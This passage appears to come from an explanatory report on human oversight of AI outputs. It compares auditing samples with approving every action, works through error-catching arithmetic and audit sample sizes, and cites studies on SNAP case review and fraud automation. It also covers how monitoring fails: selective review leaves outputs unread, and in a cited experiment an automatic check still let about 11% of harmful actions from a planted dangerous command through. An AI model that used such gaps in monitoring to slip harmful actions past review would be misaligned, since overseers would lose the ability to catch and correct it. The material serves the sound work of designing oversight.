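Team A could also spend its hours auditing a sample of actions instead of approving every one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that people catch more this way when there are many actions to approve. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and says it would be false if people kept up their catch rate as the volume rose. It also proposes letting the AI act alone where mistakes are easy to undo, within limits that a named person sets.

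With an official rule for selective review, everyone also knows which outputs nobody read. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, overloaded reviewers already skip the drafts that look safe, and an ordinary log would record those drafts as approved.

In the earlier example of 600 easy and 400 hard cases, the model gets 12 easy cases and 88 hard ones wrong. Spending three minutes on every case catches 60 of the 100 errors. Suppose the team instead spends 5 of its 50 hours auditing a random 30 easy cases and the other 45 on the hard ones, which allows 6.75 minutes per hard case. Under the checking model, reviewers would then catch about 77 of the 88 hard errors. The team would miss about 23 errors in total (11 hard and 12 easy) instead of 40, in the same number of hours.

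This calculation extrapolates a curve from one measured point to more than twice the review time at that point. It also assumes the team can recognise hard cases in advance. If the routing rule relies on the model's confidence, it will miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

The unreviewed outputs therefore need their own sampling, and a small sample can miss a large change. If the error rate on easy cases tripled from 2% to 6%, there would be about a 16% chance that the month's 30 audited cases contained no errors. Showing that it is safe to skip reviewing easy cases takes a much larger sample. Lijo's checklist requires about 3 ÷ q clean audits in a row, where q is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. At two hours per missed error, q is about 2.7% for Team A, so it would need about 110 clean audits. The easy cases, with a true error rate of 2%, would pass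 that test only 11% of the time. To show that their error rate is below 2.7%, a team would need a far larger sample, with some errors allowed.

Automated checks can share the work, but they also miss some harmful actions. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, an automatic check would have blocked 89% of the harmful actions, far more than people refused. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the other 11% would still have gone through.

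*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates two options for SNAP, the US food-aid programme: reviewing only the cases an AI flags, or adding ordinary review of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the error target with the first option and 25 with the second. With perfect flagging, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review therefore helped more when the AI missed more errors. It did not fix errors that reviewers had failed to correct in flagged cases, because those cases were not reviewed again.

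Sampling the unreviewed outputs can even reduce the total workload. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tests a rule that lets software decide on transactions alone only while recent audits show that it is accurate enough. On one set of transactions, the total share that people had to check, including the audits, depended on the audit rate:

| Automated decisions audited | Transactions that people check in total |
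|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

Doubling the audit rate from 5% to 10% reduced human work because the extra evidence let the software handle more transactions alone. Above 10%, the extra audits took more time than they saved. On two other sets of transactions, low audit rates provided so little evidence that people had to review nearly everything.
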